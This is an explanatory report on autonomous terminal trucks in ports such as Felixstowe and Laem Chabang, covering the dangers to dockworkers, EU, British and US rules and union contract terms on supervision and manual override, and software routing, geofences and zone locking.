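# Human control, manual override and programmed safeguards for driverless trucks working among people in ports

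## Driverless trucks in ports and the people around them

In ports, "autonomous truck" means a truck or terminal tractor that drives itself inside the port with nobody at the wheel. It carries containers the short distance between the quayside, where cranes load and unload ships, and the yard, where containers are stacked until a ship, train or lorry takes them on. Drivers have done this job for decades in terminal tractors, which are short lorry units that pull a low trailer. The driverless versions run on batteries, navigate by laser scanners, cameras and satellite positioning, and receive their jobs from a central computer. Salisbury (2026) points out in *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100* that they differ from autonomous lorries for public roads because they stay inside the port. But dockworkers, mechanics and visiting lorry drivers use the same ground, and a loaded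 truck can weigh more than 40 tonnes.

### From ship to gate

When a container arrives by sea, lashers (dockworkers who secure and release cargo) on deck loosen the steel rods that hold the stack down, and a quay crane lifts the container off the ship. Twistlocks, the steel cones that lock one container to the next, often still hang from its bottom corners, so stevedores on the quay pull them out by hand before the crane sets the container on a trailer. A checker, or tally clerk, confirms the container's number and condition and which truck has taken it. At an ordinary terminal, the stevedores and the checker work on foot beneath the crane, a few metres from a queue of moving trucks.

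The truck then drives to the stacks. At Felixstowe, on England's east coast, cranes on rubber tyres straddle the rows of containers. According to SCPHA's *Port of Felixstowe Bolsters Operations with Arrival of New AeRTG Cranes*, the port's newer cranes can lift one container over six others and span seven rows plus a roadway. They can work automatically, but an operator in a remote-control suite handles the lift to or from the vehicle. Visiting hauliers also use the roadways among the stacks. They come in through the gate, drive to the right row, wait for the crane and leave with the container. On the way they meet terminal drivers in tractors, mechanics going to a broken-down crane, and perhaps a technician plugging in refrigerated containers.

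Few of these people work for the same employer. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in *Workplace transport in ports and docks* that many drivers in docks come from outside firms or are members of the public, and that some do not know the site. The Port of Felixstowe (2024) tells visiting drivers to stay in their vehicles except in an emergency. It also tells them to wear a high-visibility vest and a safety hat, a sensible precaution because drivers do climb down to adjust their trailers in areas set aside for that.

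An autonomous truck replaces the terminal driver, but most of the other people around it stay where they were. Hutchison Ports runs both Felixstowe and Terminal D at Laem Chabang in Thailand. According to the company, the Thai terminal's operating system issues a job order, and the fleet management system, the software that gives trucks their jobs, routes and right of way, plans a path from the truck's current position to its destination. The truck then drives that path. A quayside checker can still change the job at the last minute, as with a human driver. According to Multimodal's *Port of Felixstowe deploys first autonomous trucks*, the fleet management system at Felixstowe holds a digital map of the port, and each truck combines that map with satellite positioning to track where it is.

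Hutchison puts the trucks' positioning accuracy at 2 cm. Port of Felixstowe's *Haulier Information*, a list of answers for visiting drivers, includes this figure under safety features. That accuracy is good for parking under a crane, but it has no bearing on whether the truck will detect a stevedore.

### Fences and mixed traffic

In 1993 Europe Container Terminals opened the first terminal to use driverless vehicles, the Delta terminal in Rotterdam, and fenced people out of the area where the vehicles work. These automated guided vehicles (AGVs) are flat carriers that follow fixed routes between the quay cranes and the container stacks. The stacks stand end-on to the water. AGVs serve the waterside end, vehicles with human drivers serve the landside end, and automatic cranes carry containers between the two, so the two kinds of traffic never meet. Keeping people and driverless vehicles apart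 by fences, gates, separate routes or separate hours is called segregation. A segregated AGV can be fairly simple, because nobody should be in front of it.

In mixed traffic, by contrast, driverless vehicles, human-driven vehicles and people on foot use the same ground at the same time. Existing ports tend towards it because of their layout. At Felixstowe, hauliers and the port's own trucks both drive among the stacks to reach the cranes. To separate them, the port would have to build a second set of roadways, or turn the stacks round and buy different cranes, while still serving ships. Most British ports face some version of this problem. In *UK ports must move beyond automation trials to seize a global opportunity*, Cracknell (2026) says that over 95% of UK ports have legacy infrastructure and little room to develop, and expects automation there to arrive piecemeal and in mixed traffic.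 Cracknell is a director at Zenzic, a government-backed body that promotes self-driving transport, and has an interest in calling this an opportunity, but that does not affect the point about layout.

Cost also favours mixed traffic. A port can buy thirty trucks, see how they perform, and keep its drivers for the rest of the work, whereas a fenced terminal has to be ready all at once. Even in Rotterdam, the newer purchases follow this pattern. Port Technology's *APMT Maasvlakte II expands automated tractor fleet* describes a terminal that has received 10 of a planned 30 automated tractors, which will run between its landside cranes and its rail terminal. Acceptance trials of the first five in November 2025 included mixed traffic.

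A port with mixed traffic usually still keeps some segregation. At Laem Chabang the trucks run among other vehicles with no separation, but most of the people who used to stand beneath the crane no longer do. Hutchison moved the stevedores to a protected station in the backreach, the strip behind the crane's legs, where they handle twistlocks. The checkers sit in a cabin and inspect containers through cameras. A painted walkway no longer protects pedestrians once the stack beside it has moved, and Northern Ireland's safety regulator, in HSENI's *Traffic movements in ports and docks* (2019), reminds ports that separating pedestrians from vehicles is harder where layouts change regularly. HSENI lists measures including temporary barriers, separate walking routes and areas closed to pedestrians, with extra controls where a task brings someone on foot into a high-risk area.

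If a port doesn't fence off its driverless trucks, someone has to write down the conditions in which they may drive themselves. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. They cover the place, weather, light, speed and other traffic that the vehicle is designed for. Parts of Felixstowe's operational design domain are public. The trucks work inside the terminal, alongside conventional vehicles, at no more than 20 mph. Public descriptions are vaguer about weather. Maritime Professional's *HPH Trust Unveils Hong Kong's First Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026) credits six trucks at Hong Kong's Terminal 4 with "24/7 all-weather performance", but nobody could test that claim without a definition of "all-weather". A usable operational design domain would state how much rain the trucks can drive in and how many metres of visibility they need in fog.

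### Felixstowe, from two trucks to a hundred

Felixstowe is Britain's largest container port and was the first in Europe to put autonomous trucks into mixed traffic. The trucks are supplied by Westwell, a Shanghai company that began working with Hutchison in 2018 and supplied Laem Chabang in Thailand from 2020. By mid-2023, according to Splash247's *Felixstowe readies for autonomous trucks*, the fifteen trucks at Laem Chabang had handled more than 334,000 TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units, the standard measure of container traffic).

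Published accounts disagree about when Felixstowe started using driverless trucks, mainly because they refer to different events. The port says the first trucks arrived in mid-August 2022. In December 2022 it announced that two of them were entering service (Wiggin, 2023, *Port of Felixstowe Adds Autonomous Trucks to Drive Container Handling Efficiency*). They carried containers between Trinity Terminal and a rail terminal inside the port, away from the ships. Cracknell dates operation from June 2023, but according to WorldCargo News, that is when the port ordered 100 trucks. The first 12 of those arrived in October.

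Work at the quayside began on 22 April 2024. The port divided it into four phases, each on predesignated routes, and the first phase brought the trucks into full mixed traffic beside the ships for the first time. Before it started, the port trained employees and visiting hauliers in the safety rules. By early 2025, 34 trucks were working at Trinity Terminal. Highways News' *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet* describes this deployment as Europe's first successful use of autonomous trucks in mixed traffic. The port ordered 34 more in September 2025 and received the first two on 20 November. Multimodal's *Port of Felixstowe receives second Autonomous Truck order* (2025) reports the delivery and a plan to retrofit the newer trucks' improvements to the older ones. A third order in July 2026 took the fleet to 100.

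On those figures, the third batch is 32 trucks, and the 2023 "order" for 100 looks more like an agreement that the port has since filled in three instalments. Trans.INFO's *Felixstowe to expand autonomous truck fleet to 100 units* gives the same interpretation. In a July statement carried in Port Technology's *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100 units*, Westwell's founder, Kenny Tan, spoke of "100 autonomous trucks in operation", but he was commenting on an order, so the trucks may not all have been running. The last firm count of trucks at work is 34, from November 2025.

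Other British ports are following. In November 2025 PD Teesport's *Autonomous Horizontal Transport In Teesport Container Terminal 2* (2025) invited bids for autonomous vehicles to join the existing operation at a container terminal in north-east England, and by November 2026 PD Teesport had announced a £3.81 million deal with Westwell. Ports of Auckland, however, gave up its driverless container carriers in 2022.

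### How dangerous ports already are

People were getting hurt in ports long before trucks became driverless, and a fair judgment of autonomous trucks needs to start from that. The data on these injuries are poor. HSE states that transport accidents in docks kill or seriously injure people every year, mostly when people are struck or crushed or fall from vehicles, but gives no count. The detailed analysis of the sector listed under HSE's *Health and safety statistics* dates from February 2012, covers the three years to 2010/11, and combines ports with the rest of logistics.

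RNZ's *Port fatalities under scrutiny* combined the logs of New Zealand's two responsible agencies and found eight deaths and at least 230 non-fatal incidents at ports between 2011 and 2014. Three of the deaths happened aboard ships. The logs cover every kind of accident, so the share due to vehicles is unknown. Worldwide, the International Transport Workers' Federation counted more than 50 dockworkers killed, from all causes, in the year to December 2018. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Reducing the dangers of dock work* (2026) repeats that figure.

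The only available death rate comes from a trade union, Unite, which was arguing that docks are not low risk. In 2012, according to SHP's *Deadly docks are not low risk warns union*, Unite put the death rate in British docks at five times the national average of 0.6 per 100,000 workers and cited a magazine's estimate of about one death a month. Five times 0.6 is 3 per 100,000, and twelve deaths a year at that rate would require 400,000 dockworkers, several times as many as Britain has, so either the rate is too low or the monthly count is too high.

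At the lower rate, one death would be expected in about 33,000 years of work. Felixstowe's 34 trucks running since early 2025, plus whatever part of the second batch has been running since that November, add up to between 60 and 100 truck-years by December 2026. Tan claims that one truck does the work of four drivers, which is plausible for a machine that runs round the clock, so the total would be 400 driver-years at most. Even an accident-free record over so short a period would prove very little about the risk of death.

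HSE's *Publications and guidance* describes an accident involving a tally clerk in high-visibility clothing who was checking containers on a quayside while a large forklift worked between the containers and a crane. The forklift's mast restricted the driver's forward view, and the clerk stepped into the machine's path as the driver turned to check the clearance. The clerk suffered serious head injuries and made a near-full recovery. HSE's investigators blamed poor organisation, too little room to manoeuvre, inadequate segregation, contractors who did not cooperate and a lack of effective supervision. An autonomous vehicle might well have stopped in time, because a laser scanner would have kept monitoring the path ahead, but it would not have fixed the problems the investigators identified.

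### One truck, one person

A mechanic may step out from behind a parked trailer while an autonomous truck is coming down the row at 20 mph, about nine metres per second. In an ordinary tractor, the driver watches the road, brakes, and can reverse if a wheel has stopped on someone's foot. In a driverless truck, those jobs are split among other people or systems.

Braking comes first, and only the truck itself is quick enough to do it. Programmed safeguards are limits and reactions that engineers build in beforehand and that work without anyone making a decision at the time. They include a speed cap and a geofence, which is a software boundary that the vehicle may not cross. The safeguard that matters most to the mechanic is the protective stop, which the vehicle makes by itself when it detects a person, an obstacle or a fault. It fails if the sensors miss the mechanic. Hutchison calls the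 protective stop an "emergency safety stop", which can be confusing because in machine safety an emergency stop is one that a person triggers, by a button or a command, and that somebody must deliberately reset. That kind of stop fails if nobody notices the danger in time or nobody can reach the button.

Human control means that a person has authority over the truck and the means to exercise it. This person is usually a supervisor, who monitors driverless vehicles, often from a distance, without driving them. Laem Chabang adds software to its yard cameras that raises an alert when people enter restricted areas, and a safety team responds. This can keep the next truck out of the row, but it will rarely help someone when a truck is already nine metres away. Visiting hauliers have even less control. After an incident, the Port of Felixstowe wants them to stay in the cab if it is safe, call an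 emergency number, and not approach or touch the driverless truck.

A driverless truck that cannot continue safely should go to a safe state, which usually means stationary with the brakes on. Stopping is usually right, but if the truck has come to rest on someone or is blocking an ambulance, somebody must be able to move it. Manual override is any means by which a person takes a truck out of self-driving mode and commands its movement. On a converted tractor with a cab, this can be as simple as climbing in. The six trucks in Hong Kong have no cab, so anyone who needs to move one manually must do it from outside, either with a portable controller or by remote driving, which means steering and braking using a video feed and a data link.

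## What law and labour agreements require

In a port control room, one person may watch thirty driverless trucks while another steers a single truck by video. European law gives these two workers quite different powers. Britain wrote most of its relevant rules before anyone needed to distinguish between the two jobs. On the US East Coast, a union contract probably affects driverless trucks more than any safety regulation does.

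The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a Directive from 2006. Annex III lists the health and safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine in the EU. Trucks sold lawfully under the Directive can stay in service, so European terminals will run trucks under both sets of rules for years. Industry groups asked for more time on the cybersecurity requirements, which matter for any truck that receives commands over a network. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), in April 2026 the Commission foresaw no delay.

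### What a supervisor may do

Section 3.1.1 of Annex III defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". A truck that depends on a remote person to spot pedestrians and brake for them does not meet this definition, however well it steers itself. The supervisor is the person responsible for supervising such machinery. The supervisory function is a device for remote but not continuous surveillance of the machinery. It receives information or alerts and sends back "limited orders".

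Section 3.2.4 limits a supervisor to stopping the truck, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The equipment may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the truck's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and when the truck's protective devices are working.

Suppose a loose strap blows across a truck's laser scanner and the truck stops between two stacks. The supervisor gets an alert and looks at the cameras. If the scanner still works, the supervisor can restart the truck or send it somewhere out of the way, but the truck will stop again if it still detects something ahead. Section 3.3 requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor orders the truck to move. If the strap has disabled the scanner, the supervisor can't move the truck, and somebody has to go out to it.

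That is reasonable for a loose strap but could be a serious problem after a collision. If a truck has come to rest on someone and the impact has smashed a scanner, the supervisory function must not let the supervisor reverse the truck off them. The port needs to arrange another way to move the truck before an accident happens.

Read literally, section 3.2.4 would also prevent a supervisor from stopping a truck after the cameras fail, because the supervisor must be able to see the truck to stop it as well as to start it. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the truck stop automatically whenever the supervisor loses the view, and by keeping the emergency stop, which has its own rules in Annex III, separate from the supervisory function.

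The last sentence of the section, which has the largest consequences for a port, bars a truck from running while its supervisory function is inactive. Although the truck has to be safe without anyone's constant attention, it may not run without a working connection to the supervisor's equipment. On the natural reading, a network failure that cuts off the control room has to stop every truck in the port, including any on a crossing or under a crane.

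Whether the supervisory function is "active" when nobody is at the desk is open to argument. The stricter reading, that a supervisor must be there, makes more sense because section 3.2.4 requires alerts about dangerous situations that need the supervisor to intervene, and these are useless if nobody is there to receive them. A manufacturer might argue instead that the function is active whenever the link is up and the alarms are on, since section 3.1.1 defines it as surveillance by a device. Annex III sets no limit on how many trucks one person may supervise, but it does require the information to give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machinery's operation, movement and safe positioning. A port will find that harder to demonstrate as the number of trucks per supervisor rises.

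Section 3.2.4 applies only "where relevant", which also needs explaining. The Commission is preparing a guide, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that the drafters were still finalising the part on autonomous mobile machines. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding even when finished. A supplier designing a truck for 2027 has to interpret the wording itself and be ready to defend its interpretation.

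### A fence, detection, or both

Under section 3.3.3, autonomous mobile machinery must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices intended to detect any person, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk. It must do both if the risk assessment shows that this is necessary.

A traditional AGV terminal can rely on the enclosure, but a port with mixed traffic has to rely on detection because hauliers and stevedores work inside the port fence with the trucks. The European Union has left much of the detail to engineers. Section 3.3.3 sets no distance, no minimum size of person and no acceptable rate of missed detections; such figures come from technical standards for sensors and brakes. A port can still combine the two conditions, for example by fencing the strip where stevedores handle twistlocks and relying on detection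 everywhere else.

The same section requires self-propelled machinery and its trailers to slow down, stop and stay stationary safely in all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions the manufacturer allows. Detecting a person only helps if the truck can stop in time, so a truck allowed to carry a full container at 20 mph on wet concrete must be able to brake safely in those conditions. The combined movements of a machine and its trailer must also not endanger people. This matters for terminal tractors because the trailer cuts inside the tractor's path on a turn and can hit someone who was never in front of the truck.

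A steering failure must not affect the safety of an autonomous machine, and a machine that drives itself to a charger must not hit anyone on the way. The instructions must state where the manufacturer intends the machine to travel and work and where its danger zones are, so that a port can check whether its yard matches. Section 3.6.1 requires a horn and lights on machines that carry a driver but has no equivalent rule specifically for autonomous ones. A manufacturer may well fit a horn and lights to an autonomous machine after assessing the risks.

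Annex III governs how manufacturers design trucks, while the way ports use them falls mainly under workplace law, which in the EU builds on Directive 2009/104/EC. Under the directive, employers must organise work so that people on foot stay out of the area where self-propelled equipment operates. If a job can be done only with people there, employers must take measures to prevent the equipment from injuring them.

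### A remote driver has different rules

The Regulation defines a driver as an operator responsible for a machine's movement, whether they ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. So someone who steers a port truck by video is a driver. They aren't restricted to stopping the truck, starting it and moving it to safety, and can take it anywhere the controls and the port's rules permit.

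Section 3.3.3 requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically and immediately in four situations: the driver loses control, the machine receives a stop signal, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A validation signal is a regular message confirming that the link still works. The manufacturer chooses the time limit. At 20 mph, even a one-second limit would let a truck travel about nine metres before it started to brake.

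The duty to detect people explicitly applies only to autonomous machinery. If a remote-controlled machine could hit or crush someone in normal use, section 3.6.1 requires it either to signal its movements or to have a means of protecting people. A flashing light might be enough. A truck that switches from autonomous mode to remote driving could therefore lawfully switch off some of its person detection, if the risk assessment supports this. That would be a poor choice in a busy yard, because a driver looking at a screen needs more help than one in a cab.

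The line between supervising and driving is blurred when a supervisor moves a truck "to a safe position". It is supervision if the supervisor sends an order and the truck finds its own way with its safety functions running. If the supervisor turns a steering wheel, it looks like driving, and the rules for remote-controlled machinery ought to apply. A truck that offers both modes needs a clear changeover between them, so that nobody assumes it is detecting people when its designer left that job to the driver.

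### Which trucks the Regulation covers

Article 2 of the Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the approval law for vehicles intended for public roads. Driverless trucks built only for port use are not covered by that approval law, so they count as machinery, as do automated guided vehicles (AGVs). Manufacturers of vehicles built mainly for ports can apply for road approval, but they must still comply with machinery law. Machinery that also travels on public roads has a separate approval law, Regulation (EU) 2025/14. In April 2026, the European Commission was still drafting that regulation's detailed requirements.

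A converted road tractor is harder to classify because the original vehicle has road approval, but its self-driving equipment is for use only inside the port. Article 2 does not specifically address this case, and a prudent supplier would treat the converted truck as machinery.

A port can also take on a manufacturer's duties. The European Union treats machines that work together under common control as a single machine, and counts anyone who makes a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. A port that buys trucks from one company and a fleet management system from another, then connects them itself, could therefore count as the manufacturer of the combined machine.

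### The AI Act after July 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, separately requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Among other things, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state.

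Few port trucks would ever have come under Article 14 automatically. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk only if it meets both of two conditions: the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product. A truck that detects people with conventional laser scanners and fixed rules wouldn't qualify, but one that relies on a neural network might, because the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment where machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. It is disputable whether this covers a network that stops learning before the truck goes on sale.

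*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply. Article 14, which requires human oversight, is not among them, so it doesn't apply directly to port trucks. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, port trucks are subject to the supervision rules already in Annex III.

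The Commission will have to reconcile Article 14, which expects a person to be able to override an AI system's output, with the Machinery Regulation, which deliberately prevents a supervisor from overriding a truck's safety functions. If the truck's software classifies a plastic bag as a child, even a supervisor who is quite sure it is a bag can't order the truck to ignore it. This restriction is worth keeping, because a supervisor with an override would sooner or later mistake a child for a bag. Without an override, a false alarm means a blocked lane and a walk across the yard.

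The 2026 amendments also affect which software counts as a safety component. According to an EU recital, AI intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. That seems to exclude software that only picks the quickest route. But the new definition also covers parts whose failure endangers people. A fleet management system that decides which truck has right of way could easily fit that description, whatever its supplier intended.

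### Great Britain: old machinery rules and broad duties

None of this applies at Felixstowe, because Great Britain kept the old Directive's requirements in its Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008. Those regulations have rules for drivers, including those using a remote control, but none for supervisors of autonomous machines, so a manufacturer has to rely on the general duty to assess risks and design them out where possible. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers follow newer EU product rules. The EU Regulation itself applies in Northern Ireland.

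The port's main duties come from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which doesn't mention driverless trucks but is general enough to cover them. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 extends this to people they don't employ, which in a port means visiting hauliers, contractors' mechanics and ships' crews. Section 6 puts duties on those who design, make or supply equipment for use at work.

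"Reasonably practicable" means that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If prosecuted, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A port that puts autonomous trucks into mixed traffic should therefore be able to show why it did not separate them from people. It might well persuade a court that a second set of roadways would cost too much, but it would have more trouble explaining why it hadn't moved a checker into a cabin.

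More specific regulations require employers to organise workplaces so that pedestrians and vehicles can move around safely, and firms that share a site must cooperate on safety. Under the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, remote-controlled vehicles that could endanger people must stop automatically when they leave their control range. If the danger is crushing or impact, the vehicle generally also needs features that guard against it. Britain has no counterpart to the rule that a truck can't run without an active supervisory function, so each port has to decide in its own risk assessment whether to require one.

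HSE's code of practice for docks, *Safety in docks* (L148), dates from 2014, eight years before the first autonomous truck reached Felixstowe, but its legal status still makes it important. If a prosecutor proves that a port did not follow the relevant part of the code, a court will find the port at fault unless the port shows that it complied with the law in some other way. A port with driverless trucks can depart from advice that assumes a driver, but it needs evidence that its alternative works.

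The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mostly does not apply inside ports. It creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles on roads, with safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. British traffic law defines a road as a highway or any other road to which the public has access. A terminal that admits only staff and drivers with business there will usually fall outside that definition, although a court would look at who actually gets in. An autonomous truck would need to comply with road law if it crossed a port estate road that anyone can use, or a public road between a terminal and a container depot.

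### The United States: rules for drivers

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates marine terminals under rules known as Part 1917, none of which are specific to driverless trucks. Employers must set up vehicle routes and traffic rules, mark out areas for employees to walk to and from places where cargo is moving, and give high-visibility vests to those working near container-handling equipment or in traffic lanes. They may let only competent people operate power-driven vehicles.

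Some of these rules are easy to program. For example, the first two vehicles in a line for loading or unloading a ship must stay at least 20 feet apart, and a fleet management system can keep that gap more reliably than a tired driver. Other rules make little sense without a driver, such as the requirement that employers direct drivers to warn employees in traffic lanes that a vehicle is approaching. A driverless truck could warn them with a horn or a light, but OSHA hasn't specified what would be enough.

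Where no specific rule fits, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The clause protects a company's own employees. Inspectors can sometimes hold a terminal operator responsible for hazards to other firms' workers, but many American port hauliers are self-employed, and the clause covers them much less clearly than section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act does.

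### The East and Gulf Coast contract

Terminals from Maine to Texas that want autonomous trucks also have to deal with the dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). The union's six-year *Master Contract* with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations, runs until 30 September 2030. The two sides signed it on 11 March 2025, and the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement* gives 18 March as its effective date.

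Article XI bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment, and defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". FreightWaves reported that the ILA's president, Harold Daggett, had already used those words when the union was negotiating the previous contract.

The article mentions cranes, but not driverless trucks. A truck that carries containers is presumably container-handling equipment, so whether the ban covers it depends on how much human interaction it needs. An employer could point out that a person supervises the truck, can stop it and sometimes restarts it, and that a truck built to the EU rules can't run without a supervisory function. The union could reply that the ban was meant to prevent trucks from completing a whole shift without anyone touching a control. Both arguments are plausible, and the definition is too short to settle the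 question.

Before buying a truck that the ban doesn't cover, an employer must write to the union, explaining the truck's effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity and setting out the proposed staffing. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the remaining issues. After that, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearing to decide. The full process can take about seven months plus the hearing, and the employer may not buy the truck until it is complete. According to Supply Chain Dive, the ILA's executive vice-president, Dennis Daggett, presented this earlier consultation as one of the union's gains.

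Under the contract, the union can ask for an independent audit of new technology. A terminal that has broken Article XI pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for workers, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. The contract also bars employers from using automation or artificial intelligence to do clerical work. This could complicate a driverless system whose software records which truck has taken a container and assigns that truck its next job.

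The requirement for a human is much more specific for yard cranes. An ILA operator may work remotely but must control the crane's vertical and horizontal movement. Each crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving a ship and the gate at the same time. According to an appendix, which gives no data, skilled operators with cameras and anti-sway controls can place containers in stacks with gaps of only two inches. Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes are banned.

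There is no such minimum for trucks, so much depends on what the two sides agree. If the union secured one operator per truck, a truck running all week would need 168 hours of staffing, or just over four people on 40-hour weeks. If one autonomous truck replaces four drivers, as Westwell's founder claims, the employer would save no labour under that agreement.

Jobs are the union's main concern. Fortune (2025) reported that the union feared machines, especially semi-automated cranes, would replace workers. Members approved the contract with nearly 99% in favour, after winning a 62% rise in the top hourly wage over six years. Employers wanted to be free to modernise. According to Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted*, both sides presented the deal as protecting existing jobs while allowing technology that would make ports safer and more efficient and create new jobs. On the West Coast, where a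 different union represents dockworkers, employers won the right to automate in 2008, and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach use driverless container carriers.

Someone who watches one truck should notice trouble sooner than someone who watches thirty, so the union's position may help safety. But Article XI sets no standard for how quickly that person must be able to stop the truck, so the operator it requires is not necessarily a safeguard. The EU's rules specify what the supervisor's equipment must do, but not how many supervisors a port must employ.

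| Who | What they must be able to do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous truck, EU | Detect people and obstacles, work in an enclosed zone, or both; perform its safety functions by itself | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 3.3 and 3.3.3, from 20 January 2027 |
| Supervisor, EU | See the truck and its working area, receive alerts, and stop, start or move it to safety | Annex III, 3.2.4, from 20 January 2027 |
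| Remote driver, EU | Steer, slow and stop the truck, which must stop itself if control or the signal is lost | Annex III, 3.3.3, from 20 January 2027 |
| Person overseeing high-risk AI in machinery, EU | Oversee the system effectively, in a form the Commission has yet to specify | Additions to Annex III reflecting AI Act Article 14, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Port employer, Great Britain | Protect employees and visitors so far as is reasonably practicable, and prove it in court if necessary | Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 |
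| Terminal employer, US | Set routes and traffic rules, and let only competent people operate vehicles | OSHA Part 1917 |
| ILA yard-crane operator, US East and Gulf coasts | Control the crane's vertical and horizontal movement, on site or remotely | USMX–ILA contract, Article XI |
| ILA and terminal employer, US East and Gulf coasts | Settle staffing, by agreement or arbitration, before the employer buys new technology | USMX–ILA contract, Article XI |

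## Routes, zones and speed limits set by software

Before an autonomous truck detects anyone, software has set which roads it may use, how fast it may go and which other trucks must wait. These limits prevent some dangerous encounters, so the truck has to rely on its sensors and brakes less often. But the limits depend on an accurate map, an accurate position and a working radio link, and most of them apply only to vehicles the software controls, not to visiting hauliers or mechanics on foot.

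### From a job to a moving truck

Suppose a quay crane is about to unload a container bound for row 12 of the yard. The terminal operating system issues a job and the fleet management system plans the route, as at Laem Chabang. The fleet management system also chooses the truck and sends commands to its driving software, as Muthakana, Westerink-Duijzer and van Stekelenburg explain in *Status of CAT in public and private areas* (2026), a Dutch review of connected and automated transport.

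The route is a line on a digital map, divided into segments that can be as short as two metres. Much as in railway signalling, the fleet management system reserves each segment for one truck, and every other truck under its control must stay out until that truck has left. A tractor and trailer 16 metres long would occupy at least eight two-metre segments. It would also need enough reserved road ahead to stop if the next reservation didn't arrive. Each new reservation therefore has to reach the truck well before the end of its reserved road.

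The truck reports its position as it approaches each zone. The fleet management system checks the position against the truck's reservation and either extends the reservation or lets the truck stop. *Hybrid quantum-classical computation for automatic guided vehicles scheduling*, a 2023 paper based on a working factory, allows one vehicle per zone and requires a minimum gap between one vehicle leaving and the next entering. Ports need a generous gap because a truck at full speed that reports once a second can be nine metres past its last reported position.

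Where routes cross, the software also sets right of way, often by fixing the crossing order in advance to keep the quay cranes busy. The most efficient order isn't necessarily safe, so reservations of route segments must take precedence over it. A late truck may go first, but it may not enter a segment that another truck still has reserved.

Reservations can also cause jams. If two trucks meet head-on in a two-way lane, each holds the segment the other needs. One-way lanes prevent this, but a full loop of trucks can still lock up, each waiting for the one in front. *OpenRing* (2026) addresses this kind of deadlock on floors with one-way lanes. A jam can put people at risk if someone has to walk out among the trucks to clear it. Guy, Wilford and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Highway Automated Vehicles*, a code of practice from the British transport research company TRL, warn that recovering vehicles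 can be hazardous.

A port with trucks from several suppliers needs them all to interpret the map the same way. VDA 5050, a German standard for communication between fleet software and mobile robots, added zones in version 3.0 this year. According to The Robot Report, these include restricted areas, one-way routes and areas that a vehicle may enter only with the control system's permission. But BlueBotics' *VDA 5050 Explained* warns that some robots can't use zones, or can use only certain types. A truck with this limitation might stay out of a restricted area only if the fleet management system routed it around the area.

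### Boundaries that people can't see

Felixstowe's trucks follow predesignated routes, which the port can inspect in advance and hauliers can learn. Fixed routes cause problems when the ground no longer matches the map. Guy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that needs a five-metre gap where overgrown bushes have left only 4.9 metres. The vehicle stops on every pass until a remote operator lets it through, and after enough identical requests the operator may stop checking properly. In a port the obstruction might be a badly parked trailer, and the remedy is to move the trailer rather than keep clicking "proceed".

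A geofence can trigger a truck's emergency brakes if the truck starts to leave its area. It fails if the truck's measured position is wrong, because the software then applies the boundary in the wrong place. Cranes and stacks of steel containers can interfere with satellite positioning. Demonstration projects at the port of Antwerp-Bruges installed radio beacons where the satellite signal was unreliable, according to Muthakana and colleagues. A truck should also compare two independent measurements of its position and stop if they disagree.

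A geofence does not keep people out, and they can cross it without noticing. Guy and colleagues suggest putting a light pedestrian fence alongside it, which at least shows people where the boundary is.

Zone locking closes an area to driverless vehicles when a person needs to enter. The strictest version uses a gate. *Safety first in mixed-traffic operations* (2019), by the port equipment maker Kalmar, describes closed areas with physical barriers, gates and access-control systems. A worker requests entry, the fleet management system stops the vehicles inside, and the gate unlocks only once they have stopped. The lock fails if somebody props the gate open. It also fails if two people enter on one badge and only one comes out, because the software may then reopen the zone to vehicles with the other person still inside.

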